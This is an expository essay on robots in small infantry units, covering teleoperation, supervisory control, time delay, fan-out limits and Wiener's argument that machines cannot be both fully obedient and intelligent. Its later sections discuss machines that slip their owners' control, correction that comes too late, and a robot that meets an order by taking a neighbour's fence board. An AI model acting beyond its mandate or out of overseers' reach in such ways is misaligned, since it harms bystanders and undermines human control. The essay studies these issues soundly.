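# Robots as Partners or Instruments in Small Military Units, and the Limits of Master-Slave Control

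## Small units, their robots and the division of initiative

Infantry soldiers fight in fire teams, squads and platoons, small units of about four to forty people whose leaders fight alongside them. Armies have begun to add robots to these units, mostly uncrewed ground vehicles (UGVs). A robot that only carries out an operator's commands is an instrument. A partner also contributes judgement to the shared task, for example by warning of a danger or proposing a different route, and adapts to the people it works with. Much of the difference lies in initiative, which means acting, sending a message or changing a plan without being ordered to at that moment. How much initiative a robot should have depends on what the people around it are doing.

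### The unit and its leaders

The fire team is the smallest of these units. In the U.S. Army's *ATP 3-21.8* (2024), the manual for the rifle platoon and squad, it has four soldiers: a leader, a rifleman, a grenadier and an automatic rifleman, who carries a light machine gun. Two teams and a squad leader make a squad of nine. Three rifle squads, a weapons squad of nine with machine guns and Javelin anti-tank missiles, and a headquarters of three (platoon leader, platoon sergeant, radio operator) make a platoon of 39, not counting an attached medic. Other armies use different numbers but group teams into squads and squads into platoons in much the same way.

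When a squad attacks, one team shoots to keep the enemy's heads down while the other moves. The squad leader chooses roughly where each team goes and which sector it covers, controls where and how fast it fires, and calls in mortars or artillery and corrects their aim. The squad leader also reports enemy sightings to the platoon leader, and ammunition and casualties to the platoon sergeant. The team leaders do a smaller version of the same job while taking part in the firefight.

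In *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots*, Young and Kott (2016) of the Army Research Laboratory expect the person controlling a unit's robots to be a soldier on foot who must keep fighting as a member of the platoon and can give the robots only limited attention. They treat this as a constraint on the design of the robots and their control devices.

Soldiers in a platoon also pass information upward without being asked. The U.S. Army manual requires a rifleman in a tactical situation to tell the team leader everything they see and hear. The assistant machine gunner watches for friendly soldiers who stray between the gun and its target, and recommends corrections to the gunner's aim. A machine gunner on loan to a rifle squad advises its leader on the best way to use the gun. Even the lowest-ranking soldiers are therefore expected to speak up, and a robot that takes over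 a soldier's post without reporting or advising does less than the soldier did.

### What the robots do

Armies mostly give ground robots work that riflemen would otherwise be killed or wounded doing. Scouting is the clearest example, because the soldiers who go first tend to find the enemy by being shot at. Judson (2023), in *US Army developing integrated formations of robots and humans*, quotes the aim of the Army's plan for mixed formations: "We should never again trade blood for first contact." The retired Australian general Mick Ryan (2026) opens *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* with a similar line from two writers on Ukraine, who explain that robots go to the enemy first to protect the infantry.

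Carrying supplies is duller work but probably just as valuable, since a soldier on foot can bring only so much water and ammunition. Peck (2026) reports in *US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic* that the US Army plans to test supply-hauling robots for the Arctic at Camp Ripley, Minnesota. A vehicle that takes ammunition forward can also bring a wounded soldier back, which matters to a platoon because its own riflemen must otherwise stop fighting to carry litters. Riflemen also serve on the teams that breach wire and minefields, where losing a machine is much easier to bear than losing a person. In *How autonomous tech can make combat engineering safer*, Army captain Michael Hamilton (2025) argues that autonomous machines would make combat engineering units more efficient as well as safer.

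Some robots carry weapons. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes an experiment by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which four ground vehicles detected, tracked and engaged simulated threats.

Young and Kott add guard duty, using the example of a platoon that has to clear several three-storey buildings. Each time it finishes one, it leaves a squad behind so that the enemy cannot slip back in. A platoon of 39 soldiers therefore has nearly a quarter of its strength on guard after the first building and nearly half after the second. Leaving only a few acoustic sensors would free those soldiers, but a clever enemy can fool the sensors. Young and Kott propose leaving three to five small robots and five to ten fixed sensors, so that the whole platoon can move on. The robots would have to operate largely by themselves, because the platoon would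 free far fewer soldiers if one had to stay behind to drive each robot.

Croxton (2026), in *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots*, notes that many American UGVs are more complicated than the "attritable" ones Kyiv is buying, which are cheap enough to lose. A more complicated robot does not necessarily take more initiative, but a robot that notices a danger and suggests a way around it needs sensors and computing that a cargo cart does not. A unit may prefer four carts to one such robot.

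### Command and control

Command and control are different things. The U.S. Army's doctrine publication *ADP 6-0* (2019) defines command as the lawful authority that rank or assignment gives a commander over subordinates, and states that only an individual person can command. Control is the work of keeping what everyone does in line with what the commander wants, by watching, reporting and correcting. The U.S. Marine Corps' *MCDP 6 Command and Control* treats control as feedback, the information that comes back to a commander and changes the next order. For example, a squad leader exercises command by sending a team to a wall, and the team leader who shouts back that the wall gives no cover is providing control in the Marine sense, even though the information comes from a subordinate.

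Engineers use "control" more narrowly, for the signals that move a machine's wheels or arm. A lieutenant can leave that kind of control to a robot's own computer and still command the robot. Under Army doctrine, commanders may delegate authority but remain responsible for what their subordinates do with it.

The Marine manual also argues that a force should work through loose cooperation, like a basketball team, rather than under the exact control a chess player has over each piece. One reason is that people make mistakes, try to survive and will not behave like "mindless robots" even if a commander wants them to. The other is that war is too turbulent, and commanders are too far from the fighting, for precise control to work. Using robots removes the first problem, since a machine can be built to be mindless, but not the second, because a soldier steering a robot down a dark hallway is still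 controlling it from somewhere else.

### Teleoperation, supervisory control and autonomy

In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan defines teleoperation as extending a person's ability to sense and handle things to a remote location. The operator steers continuously, using a joystick or a master arm whose movements a slave arm copies, as in the manipulators that Goertz developed in the 1940s to handle radioactive materials.

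In supervisory control, the person gives the machine goals, limits and plans, and the machine handles the moment-to-moment work using its own sensors. A person removing a nut from a bolt by teleoperation controls each turn of the arm. A supervised arm turns the nut, pulls, measures the resistance and turns again until the nut comes free, while the person watches and can take over. Sheridan models this arrangement on a human supervisor directing a human subordinate. He includes "concerns" with accomplishments and difficulties in his list of what the machine sends back, which suggests that no sharp line separates a well-supervised machine from a partner.

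Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017) warn in *Humans and Autonomy*, an Army Research Laboratory report, that the word "autonomy" can mislead in a military setting, because the dictionary defines it as freedom from outside control, while combat systems remain under ultimate human control. They describe an autonomous agent that has clear objectives, monitors its surroundings and works out its own courses of action, but remains subordinate to its supervisor, much as a soldier is to a commander. Autonomy in this sense comes in degrees and applies to particular decisions. For example, a vehicle may be free to steer round a tree but not to choose its destination.

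The division of initiative can also change during a mission. Barnes and colleagues distinguish adaptive systems, which take over a function when triggered by something such as operator overload, from adjustable ones, which take over only when the operator tells them to. The operator agrees to an adaptive system's terms before the mission starts, which is sensible because an overloaded soldier would struggle to negotiate them.

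### The ten levels of automation

The best-known scale for dividing initiative between human and machine comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their arms. According to Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the scale was a response to the common view at the time that a system was either automated or not. It has ten levels. At the first, the human does all the planning and the computer only carries out the plan. At the tenth, the computer decides whether to do the job at all and whether to tell the human.

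Three of the levels in between show how the scale works. Take a robot that has to choose a door into a building.

- At level 5 the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves. The robot picks the side door and waits for a yes.
- At level 6 the computer selects an action and tells the human in time to stop it. The robot announces the side door and goes in unless someone says no.
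- At level 9 the computer does the whole job and tells the human afterwards only if it judges that the human should know. The robot goes in, and the squad may or may not hear which door it used.

Levels 5 and 6 are almost identical on paper but produce opposite results when the squad leader is busy correcting mortar fire. The level 5 robot waits in the street for an answer, while the level 6 robot goes through a door that may be the wrong one, because nobody had time to object. Under U.S. Army command doctrine, human subordinates are expected to work in a way very close to level 6. As far as possible, they report what they intend to do, then do it unless the commander forbids it. This rule is part of mission command, in which commanders state the purpose and leave the method to their subordinates, whose judgement they are assumed to have had time to learn.

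Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance on how to build a system. Sheridan replies in his book that this was never the scale's purpose in the 1978 report. The scale is also hard to apply to a squad with a robot, because it puts on one line several things that can vary separately. Neither the platoon's Javelin missile nor a hand-driven robot with a gas sensor and a buzzer has an obvious number on it. Once the gunner launches the Javelin, it steers itself to the target and sends no messages. The robot does not choose its route, but it warns people without being asked.

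### Three questions and one building

For any arrangement between people and robots, it is more useful to ask who sets the goal, who chooses the means, and who may speak or act without being asked.

Humans and machines can divide authority differently for different decisions. Barnes and colleagues describe protocols that settle whether the human, the machine or both together have precedence. In one of their examples, a vehicle avoids a collision without waiting for permission. In another, a missile defence operator can overrule the system up to a time limit, after which it acts automatically. In a third, a machine detects an object and a person decides whether it matters.

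Suppose a squad with one small tracked camera robot has reached a two-storey house. The squad leader wants to know whether anyone is on the ground floor before sending a team in.

In the first version, a soldier drives the robot. The leader has set the goal, and the driver chooses how to reach it, down to each turn of the tracks. The robot sends back pictures but does nothing on its own initiative. If a tripwire across the front doorway appears on the screen while the driver is looking at the window above, nobody notices it. The squad also has one fewer rifleman while the soldier is driving, and if the walls block the radio signal, the robot stops where it is. Young and Kott regard highly unreliable communications as normal for small robots in towns.

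In the second version the soldier supervises. He or she marks the front door on a map, tells the robot to go through each room and send back a picture, and returns to watching the street. The leader still sets the goal, but the robot now chooses some of the means, such as its path round an overturned table, and can carry on for a while without a signal. It reports only what its task covers, such as a finished room or a blocked door. Unless somebody has put tripwires on its list of things to report, it will drive into one. Setting the goal also becomes harder. Young and Kott point out that a person will say something like "watch the shed in the back" to a machine whose map may not yet contain a shed.

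In the third version, the robot is a partner. The leader still sets the goal, which is unchanged. On its way to the front door, the robot detects the wire, stops, and sends a warning without being asked. It reports that a window on the east side looks clear, proposes entering there, and waits for an answer. A good rifleman would also have reported the wire, and a machine gunner attached to the squad gives similar advice about the gun. Whether this makes the robot a partner in any fuller sense depends on the tests researchers have proposed for teamwork, some of which demand much more.

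The third robot is the best of the three on this occasion, but it would also have stopped if the wire had been a washing line. Repeated false alarms would take up the leader's attention, and after a few of them the leader may stop reading the robot's messages. The east window might also be in the line of fire of the squad's own machine gun, which only the leader would know. The robot's proposal would then be dangerous, even though it was reasonable given everything the robot could detect. Because the robot waits for an answer, the leader can refuse. If it were allowed to proceed after twenty seconds of silence, it would save time when its proposals were safe, but in this case it would drive into friendly fire unless the leader answered in time.

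The partner does more, but the comparison must also consider how it affects the unit's effectiveness and dependability. A unit is more effective if it gets more done with the same time, attention and casualties. It is more dependable if its leader can count on what it will do, including when the radio fails or the robot makes an error. A change that improves one may worsen the other. When does moving initiative from the soldier to the machine make a small unit more effective or more dependable, and when does it make the unit less so?

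## Master-slave control and the limits set by delay and attention

The simplest way to divide initiative is to leave all of it with the soldier. The arms that Goertz built for handling radioactive materials are still the best argument for doing so. The method becomes difficult when signals are delayed or when the operator has something else to do.

### The arms at Argonne

An object can move in three directions and turn about three axes, so a general-purpose manipulator needs six independent motions and a seventh to grip. An early electric manipulator at Argonne National Laboratory, in Illinois, had a separate switch for each motion. Raymond Goertz, in *Human Factors in Design of Remote-Handling Equipment*, recalls that operators worked it slowly, by trial and error. The twist control was especially awkward because, once the tongs had swung round to the opposite side, the same turn of the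 control twisted them the wrong way.

Goertz wanted the control to stay lined up with the tool at all times, so he had the operator hold and move one arm while a similar arm behind a shielding wall copied it. Argonne called the first arm the master and the second the slave because the first controlled the second, though Goertz remarks that the whole system really becomes the slave of the operator.

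The arms also passed force back, so when the slave arm pressed against a bench, the operator felt the push through the master. Goertz called this two-way link "bilateral", and the effect is also called force reflection or force feedback. He thought it essential because he saw handling things as a series of collisions. A hand gives way as soon as it meets a table, while a rigid arm strikes the table with all the mass behind it. He expected that a rigid arm would puncture the skin of any aircraft or spacecraft it was supposed to repair.

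An Air Force laboratory tested the Model 8, one of the Argonne arms, and found that jobs took 6 to 10 times as long with it as by hand. Goertz considered this optimistic, because he believed the testers had chosen jobs the arm could do, and there were many it could never have finished. Argonne estimated that the master-slave arm was still about ten times faster than the older switch-controlled machine on most laboratory jobs, as long as the load was not too heavy for the arm.

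Goertz's group also tried moving the slave arms out of line with the master. Operators had no difficulty when the slave sat higher, lower or to one side. When it was about 30 degrees out of line with the master in angle, they slowed down and tended to make the wrong movement before correcting it. A soldier steering a robot that has turned to face him has a similar problem with left and right.

### Two meanings of master-slave

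In the narrow sense, a master-slave system is a pair of machines like Argonne's. In the broad sense, it is any system in which the machine does nothing on its own. *Telerobotics*, a handbook chapter by Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues, calls this direct control, meaning that the remote robot has no intelligence of its own and the user determines all of its motion. A soldier driving a small tracked robot with a joystick is using master-slave control in the broad sense, although there is no master arm and the joystick usually returns no force. Results from arms like Argonne's therefore do not necessarily apply to the robot.

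Engineers are gradually replacing the terms "master" and "slave", and "leader" and "follower" are now common. Teaching material from Stanford University gives "follower" as an alternative to "slave", and "patient-side robot" for the arm that operates in surgery. The mathematician Norbert Wiener treated the comparison with slavery as a serious question about obedience and intelligence, but at Argonne the terms described only which arm controlled the other.

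### Where direct control is hard to beat

At MIT, Thurston Brooks wrote a thesis under Sheridan that compared direct control with supervisory control. Brooks and Sheridan's *Superman* (1979), named after the computer system Brooks built, used six jobs that an underwater robot might have to do: fetching a tool, putting it back, removing a nut, sorting samples into buckets, turning a valve and digging. Operators tried four manual methods. Two used a master arm, one with force feedback and one without. The other two controlled the speed of the remote hand, one with a joystick and one with switches. Brooks then compared each method with a version in which the computer did the routine part of the job.

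Even with no delay and a clear picture, supervisory control improved every manual method except master-slave with force feedback. Operators who could feel the work were already so quick that the computer helped them little.

Supervision helped most when the computer had an object's position in advance. It had the position of the tool rack, so it could fetch a tool by itself. The operator had to steer the hand to the nut, whose position the computer did not have, before the computer could start unscrewing, and that steering took just as long as it had under manual control. When a squad enters an unfamiliar building, the computer will not have the positions of most objects in advance.

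The single-sentence conclusion omits some variation between jobs. In sorting and digging, operators with a master arm beat the computer even without force feedback. When there was only one camera view of the valve, the computer beat all four manual methods. Supervision generally reduced errors, but it introduced a new one. Operators sorting thirteen samples in quick succession sometimes pressed the wrong button, so the arm carried the sample to the wrong bucket.

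Only seven people took part, including Brooks, and the valve and digging results each come from a single person. The untrained operators gained more from supervision than the trained ones, who had practised for about 20 hours on average. This matters for infantry, who have many other things to practise. Brooks expected supervision to do better when operators could string several jobs together or worked long enough to get tired, but he did not test either. *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, a preliminary evaluation of another system, also reports that tasks took less time under supervision and that supervision was preferable to manual control.

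Most robots in a small unit are vehicles, and Niemeyer and colleagues note that people usually steer vehicles by setting a speed or an acceleration, without force feedback. This kind of steering belongs with joystick and switch control, which supervision improved on every job in Brooks's experiments. The exception he found matters more for an arm that defuses a bomb. The better reason to drive a squad's robot by hand is that its surroundings may be too unfamiliar for it to manage alone. *Robotic teleoperation in hazardous environments* (2026) still calls teleoperation fundamental to handling things in dangerous places, and full autonomy challenging in unstructured, safety-critical settings.

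### Moving and waiting

Steering a machine from a distance is easy only if the operator sees at once what it has done. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, measured how delays of up to 3.2 seconds changed the time operators needed to pick up a small block with a remote hand that moved in two directions. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, studied more complex tasks and found that most operators spontaneously adopted the same strategy of making a move, stopping until they could see the result, and then making the next one.

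Because people did this so regularly, Ferrell could predict how long a job would take with a delay from how they did it without one. Farajiparvar, Ying and Pandya (2020), in *A Brief Survey of Telerobotic Time Delay Mitigation*, give the formula in full. With the terms that do not depend on delay gathered into one, it is:

total time = time without delay + waits × (reaction time + delay) + delay

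Each wait adds the delay plus the fraction of a second the operator takes to react to the new picture. The extra delay at the end can be read as the time the last command, to close the grip, takes to arrive. If a job takes 10 seconds without delay and needs six waits, a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a delay of 1 second bring the total to 10 + 6 × 1.2 + 1, or 18.2 seconds, nearly twice as long.

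The same formula gives the following times for other delays, and for a version of the job that needs only one wait.

| Delay | Six waits | One wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 seconds | 13.3 seconds | 10.8 seconds |
| 1 second | 18.2 seconds | 12.2 seconds |
| 3 seconds | 32.2 seconds | 16.2 seconds |

The delay is hard to shorten, because no signal travels faster than light and a unit in the field has to accept whatever radio link it can get. It is easier to reduce the number of times the operator has to wait. If the operator can send "pick up the block" as one command and the machine works out the individual movements, most of the waits disappear. Ferrell and Sheridan proposed supervisory control for this reason in 1967, with deep space in mind.

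*Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (Black, 1970), another thesis under Sheridan, tested whether the results held for a full-sized Argonne arm with its force feedback switched off. To create the delay, Black threaded one videotape through two recorders, so that the second played each picture 3.5 seconds after the first recorded it. Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and lowered a plate over a peg. These tasks took about ten times as long with the delay. As Ferrell had found, the time rose linearly with the number of waits.

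Most of the trouble came at the end of each job, when the operator had to line things up exactly. A tighter hole made the job much harder with delay, though it made hardly any difference without it. Operators sometimes jammed the arm against something immovable and could waste several rounds of moving and waiting before they noticed. Delay made completion times longer and more erratic, with a spread about 40 to 50 percent larger relative to the average. A platoon leader waiting for a robot to finish would find the unpredictability almost as annoying as the slowness, since it makes it hard to tell anyone else when to move.

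Research on remote surgery has tested much shorter delays. In *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery* (2022), 34 people performed four tasks on a simulator. The quickest task took 18.8 seconds without delay, 23.3 seconds at 70 milliseconds and 27.9 seconds, about 50% longer, at 150 milliseconds. *Quantifying the effects of delays on telerobotic surgical operability* (2025) reports that operators recognise the problem and change their behaviour at about 150 milliseconds. At 200 to 300 milliseconds, many paused between moves. The threshold depends heavily on the task, however. *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency* reports an experiment in which people following a path began to pause between moves only when the delay exceeded 1.5 seconds.

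In another version of that experiment, the operators had to keep to a set pace. Their accuracy fell sharply when the delay exceeded 1.5 seconds, and some could not finish within the 90 seconds allowed. Moving and waiting works because a block stays where it is while the operator waits. It would work much less well for a robot that has to keep up with a squad crossing a street or get out of the way of a truck.

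Delay hampers driving much as it hampers handling objects. *Models of the effect of teleoperation transmission delay on robot movement time* (Hoffmann and Drury, 2019) discusses an experiment in which the time needed to steer a simple robot increased linearly with the delay, and analyses the case of a straight path. If a robot is moving at two metres a second, a brisk walking pace, and the driver's picture is half a second old, the robot is already a metre beyond where the driver sees it.

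Engineers can partly hide the delay by showing the operator a prediction. *Enhancing telesurgical safety with predictive digital twin synchronization* (2026) tested a digital twin, a simulation that runs alongside the real robot, on a peg-transfer task. The twin shortened the task by 13.6 percent at a delay of 900 milliseconds, but people using it at that delay were still 19.7 percent slower than people working without it at 600 milliseconds. The prediction also has to be accurate, which is harder in a rubble-filled stairwell than on a peg board.

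### Why delay can make force feedback unstable

In Goertz's mechanical arms, gears and cables carried the force directly back to the operator's hand. An electrical system has to send the force as a signal, and if that signal arrives late, the feedback can be worse than having none.

Suppose the signal takes half a second in each direction. The operator moves the master arm forward, and the remote arm touches a wall. The operator feels nothing for about a second and keeps going, so the remote arm presses harder. Then the force arrives and throws the operator's hand back. The remote arm follows and leaves the wall, but the operator still feels the wall for a while and moves too far away. Each correction comes too late and can make the next swing larger.

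Niemeyer and colleagues explain stability in terms of energy. Engineers call a system "passive" if it can never give out more energy than it has taken in, and two passive systems joined together remain stable. Delay can break this condition because a force meant to slow the hand may arrive when the hand is already moving in the same direction, and so push it along. Stiff surfaces worsen the problem, since a tiny movement against a wall produces a large force.

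In 1993 German engineers controlled a robot on the Space Shuttle Columbia from the ground, with a round-trip delay of six to seven seconds, which ruled out force feedback. On a later arm outside the International Space Station, a direct link kept the delay to about 20 milliseconds, so the operator on the ground could feel what the arm touched. A long delay therefore rules out manual control with force feedback, the one manual method that supervisory control could not improve in Brooks's experiments.

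The shuttle robot's operator rehearsed each task in a simulation without delay, then sent up the finished version for the robot to carry out with its own sensors. This works only if the sensors pick up enough about the real surroundings. Niemeyer and colleagues also describe a compromise called shared control, in which the operator steers roughly and the robot makes the fine adjustments or keeps hold of an object by itself. In both cases the robot makes some of the decisions about how to do the task. Jamming can cut the link altogether, which gives designers another reason to leave more of them to the robot.

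### How many robots one person can run

Even with a perfect link, somebody has to pay attention to the robot. Suppose it can work alone for 60 seconds before it needs help, and a soldier then needs 20 seconds to see what is wrong, decide what to do and send an order. The 60 seconds are its neglect time and the 20 seconds its interaction time. While the first robot works alone, the soldier can deal with three others, one after another, and return to the first just as its minute runs out. One person can therefore run four robots, a number known as the fan-out:

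fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = (60 + 20) ÷ 20 = 4

The measures come from Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. *Fan-out*, by Olsen and Wood, uses a slightly different version that divides activity time (how long the robot makes progress after an order) by interaction time. If the robot keeps working during the 20 seconds the soldier spends on it, its activity time is 80 seconds and the answer is again four. If it stands still during those 20 seconds, its activity time is 60 seconds and the answer is three. The soldier is still looking after four robots, but on average only three are working.

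Olsen and Wood illustrate the extremes with a car and a factory robot. A driver has to steer almost constantly while a car is moving, so nobody can drive two cars at once. A factory robot may take a day to set up and then run for months.

A squad leader can give robots much less attention than a full-time operator can. Each robot in the example takes 20 seconds out of every 80, so a leader who can spare only a quarter of his or her time can run one. To run two, the leader would need robots that can work alone for 140 seconds instead of 60, or a way of giving orders that takes less than nine seconds instead of 20. Even one robot may be too many in practice, because it may need its 20 seconds just when the squad comes under fire.

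Delay makes this worse. If the 20 seconds of interaction include five moves that each require a wait, a one-second delay lengthens the interaction to 27 seconds by Ferrell's formula. The robot then takes up 31 percent of one person's time, so the squad leader who can spare only a quarter cannot keep even one robot in constant use. A full-time operator's fan-out drops from four to about 3.2.

Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts: checking all the robots and choosing one, remembering what that robot was doing, working out a solution, and entering the command. In their experience, entering the command is a minor part when there are several robots, so a better joystick would probably be of limited help. Because the first two parts grow with the number of robots, the interaction time for one robot is too low an estimate for eight.

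### Why the formula tends to promise too much

Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time without any people. They put a simulated robot in a random place, gave it a random goal and timed how long it ran before it arrived or got stuck. These times were much longer than the periods real users left their robots alone. Videotapes showed that users often saw a dead end coming and redirected the robot early. Many also gave it shorter tasks than it could handle because they did not trust it to sort out small problems.

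Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, build this gap into the model. They split neglect time into how long a robot can manage by itself and how long the person thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and actual fan-out falls further below that limit as the two times diverge. The two most widely used older models both overestimated how many robots people could run, and the new one was more accurate. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) confirmed the improvement in a different test with more uncertainty about the surroundings and the robots' behaviour.

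In the earlier example, a nervous soldier might check each robot after 20 seconds, although it could have worked for 60, and so have time for only two robots instead of four. A soldier who is too trusting might leave each robot for two minutes, so that it stands idle for the second minute. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, a dissertation based on three experiments, concludes that the number of robots people can run depends on how well the robot's ability matches the way they divide their attention, not on autonomy alone. An army that buys a more capable robot may therefore see no gain until its soldiers have learned how long they can leave it.

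In contrast, *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* finds that the largest useful team is always at least as big as the fan-out. The result comes from mathematics and simulations, in which the answer depends on the order of attending to the robots and the variation in their times. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, since a simulated supervisor may not share a real soldier's doubts about the robot. The experiments with people seem the safer guide for planning a squad.

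### Where the formula breaks down

The calculation assumes that the robots are alike, independent of each other and able to wait for attention. It also uses averages, which hide the delays that occur when two robots get stuck at the same moment. One of them has to wait, even if the soldier has enough time for both over the hour. The formula treats all waiting as the same, although a cargo cart can wait on a track behind the lines without much harm, while a scout that stops in the middle of a street may be lost before anyone gets to it.

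False alarms are another omission, as *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010) points out. Suppose each robot in the example also calls the soldier needlessly once per cycle, and each call takes 10 seconds to dismiss. Each robot then needs the soldier's attention for 30 seconds out of every 80, and the soldier can run fewer than three. Robot partners are especially prone to false alarms because they may contact the soldier unasked.

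Adding robots sometimes stops helping before the operator runs out of attention. Olsen and Wood call this task saturation. If one robot can reach the target, sending three more does not get any of them there sooner. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), Olsen and Wood's users gained little from adding simulated robots beyond about eight in a search task, although other tasks show no such plateau. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, found evidence that operators may do better below their maximum capacity. Even without that benefit, a squad leader would want to keep some capacity in reserve.

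Robots that have to work together are even harder to control. *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams* explains that if a person has to coordinate them, the load grows faster than the number of robots. An operator can treat four robots searching four separate houses as four separate problems, but when the same four surround one house, the operator also has to keep them out of each other's way, which means thinking about six pairs of robots.

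### People per robot

Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, who studied robots in search and rescue, asked how many people a robot needs. Their rule of thumb for safe operation is one person for each vehicle, one for each payload (such as a camera) and one more to look after safety. A single camera robot therefore needs three people, a third of an American rifle squad. Four such robots need nine people, the whole squad, whereas the fan-out formula gave one operator for four robots.

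Fan-out measures the time needed to keep robots busy, while Murphy and Burke also count one person to study the pictures and another to watch for danger to the crew. Experience with older military machines is closer to their rule. Kansas State University's *Performance Shaping Factors for Human Robot Teams* mentions experimental ground robots that needed one operator each, and more sophisticated drones that needed several. A squad could probably use fewer people than the rule requires if the robot can drive itself and pick out what matters in its pictures, but the robot would then be making some of the judgements the extra people would have made.

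### Commanding a swarm

DARPA tried to go much further with its OFFSET programme, which aimed to give small infantry units swarms of up to 250 air and ground robots for use in cities. In *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), Julie Adams, Joshua Hamell and Phillip Walker used body sensors to estimate the workload of people commanding one of these swarms in field exercises. The estimates often exceeded the level the researchers treated as overload, but only for short periods, and the commanders completed their missions.

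This does not refute the fan-out formula, because the commander directed the hundred robots in groups. He or she chose a tactic for a group, such as surrounding a building, and the software divided the work among the robots. The commander was also a specialist who had a purpose-built display and did not have to fight, and other people prepared the vehicles and monitored safety. The study shows that one full-time supervisor can handle a large swarm. Doing so would be much harder for a squad leader who could spare only a quarter of his or her attention.

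Giving orders to groups lets one person handle more robots, but that person can see less of what each one is doing and has less power to redirect it. Perkins measured this loss. If one robot out of forty goes into the wrong courtyard, the commander may not notice, and may have no quick way to call back that robot alone.

Katia Sycara (2016) describes an effect called neglect benevolence, in which a swarm sometimes performs better if its operator waits before sending the next command. One reason is that a new command may disrupt robots that are still arranging themselves after the last one. The fan-out formula is based on the opposite assumption, that a neglected robot gradually becomes less useful. The commander of a swarm has to judge when to leave the robots alone, which a soldier trained to steer one robot with a joystick has not practiced.

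## Whether a machine can be both obedient and intelligent

A squad leader who leaves a robot alone for a minute wants it to be intelligent enough to manage on its own and obedient enough to do what the leader asked. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener argued that a machine cannot be fully both. He gave the argument as a lecture in December 1959, and *Science* published it the following May.

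### Wiener's argument

Wiener's example of a machine that learns was an IBM checkers program that went over the record of past games and changed how much weight it gave to each feature of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener took this to mean that the programmer no longer had complete control over it, even though it could still consider only a fixed list of features.

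Under the heading "Man and Slave", he compared such machines to slaves. Slavery is bad because it is cruel, he wrote, but it also contradicts itself. His reasoning has four steps:

1. We want a slave to be intelligent, so that the slave can help us with our tasks.
2. We also want the slave to be subservient.
3. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together."
4. Machines are becoming more capable, so their owners will face the same conflict, and the machines may come to dominate them.

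Step 1 is true only of some jobs. Goertz's arms were valuable because they added nothing of their own, and a cargo cart on a marked track needs little judgement. A platoon that uses only such machines avoids Wiener's problem, but it has no robot to warn it about tripwires.

The U.S. Army expects even a rifleman to report and advise without waiting for an order, so Step 2 does not quite describe what armies ask of people. An army might still reasonably want more obedience from a machine than from a soldier, because it has had less time to learn how far to trust the machine's judgement.

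Wiener supports step 3 with the example of a Greek philosopher enslaved by a less intelligent Roman. He supposes that such slaves must often have directed their masters more than they obeyed them, but he cites no actual case. His claim is also about complete obedience and complete intelligence. Nobody can have both in full, but a good sergeant has plenty of each, so the useful question is when the two conflict.

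### Obedience about ends, freedom about means

Arthur Samuel, who wrote IBM's checkers program, objected that a machine, unlike a Greek slave who wants to be free, has no purposes of its own. In a reply published in *Science* in September 1960 and partly reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. He still held this view two decades later, when his comments on Wiener's work accused Wiener's followers of "flaying the computer for man's failings" (Samuel, 1981).

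If Samuel is right, a machine can be completely obedient about ends and still be free to choose the means. The checkers program beat its programmer, but the programmer wanted it to play to win. With Sheridan's supervised arm, the person likewise decides that the nut should come off, and the arm determines how to turn it.

People rarely state their goals completely. Wiener's example is "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which a man wishes on a talisman for £200. His son dies in a factory accident, and the company sends £200 as consolation. The talisman can do this harm without a will of its own. Wiener expected similar results wherever people and machines work towards a common purpose that the people have not fully communicated.

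Briggs, Williams and colleagues give a more ordinary example in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*. A contractor asks a robot for one more plank for the floor, and the robot leaves the house and rips a board off the neighbour's fence. The problem arises because the robot obeys the contractor's order but chooses for itself how to carry it out.

Ends and means are also hard to separate. "Search the ground floor" is an end for the robot, but for the squad leader it is only a means of getting a team in safely. If the team has already gone in through the roof, a robot that keeps searching wastes time and may startle the soldiers into shooting it. The robot can detect that the order no longer makes sense only if it can infer what the order was for.

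Samuel's objection therefore weakens Wiener's fear of a machine that pursues its own purposes, but it does not remove the need for judgement. A machine that chooses how to carry out an order has to fill in what the order left out, and it can do so wrongly.

### Correction that comes too late

Wiener thought that having a person watch a machine and stop it when it goes wrong would often fail, because people may be too slow to notice the mistake. He compared the owner of a fast machine, who cannot tell when to switch it off, to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he cannot sense his body's position. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier.

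Most of a platoon's ground robots are slow enough for a person to follow, but the squad leader is usually too busy watching something else to do so. A robot working alone at two metres a second for 60 seconds covers 120 metres before anyone checks on it. If it misunderstood the order after the first ten seconds, it has gone 100 metres in the wrong direction.

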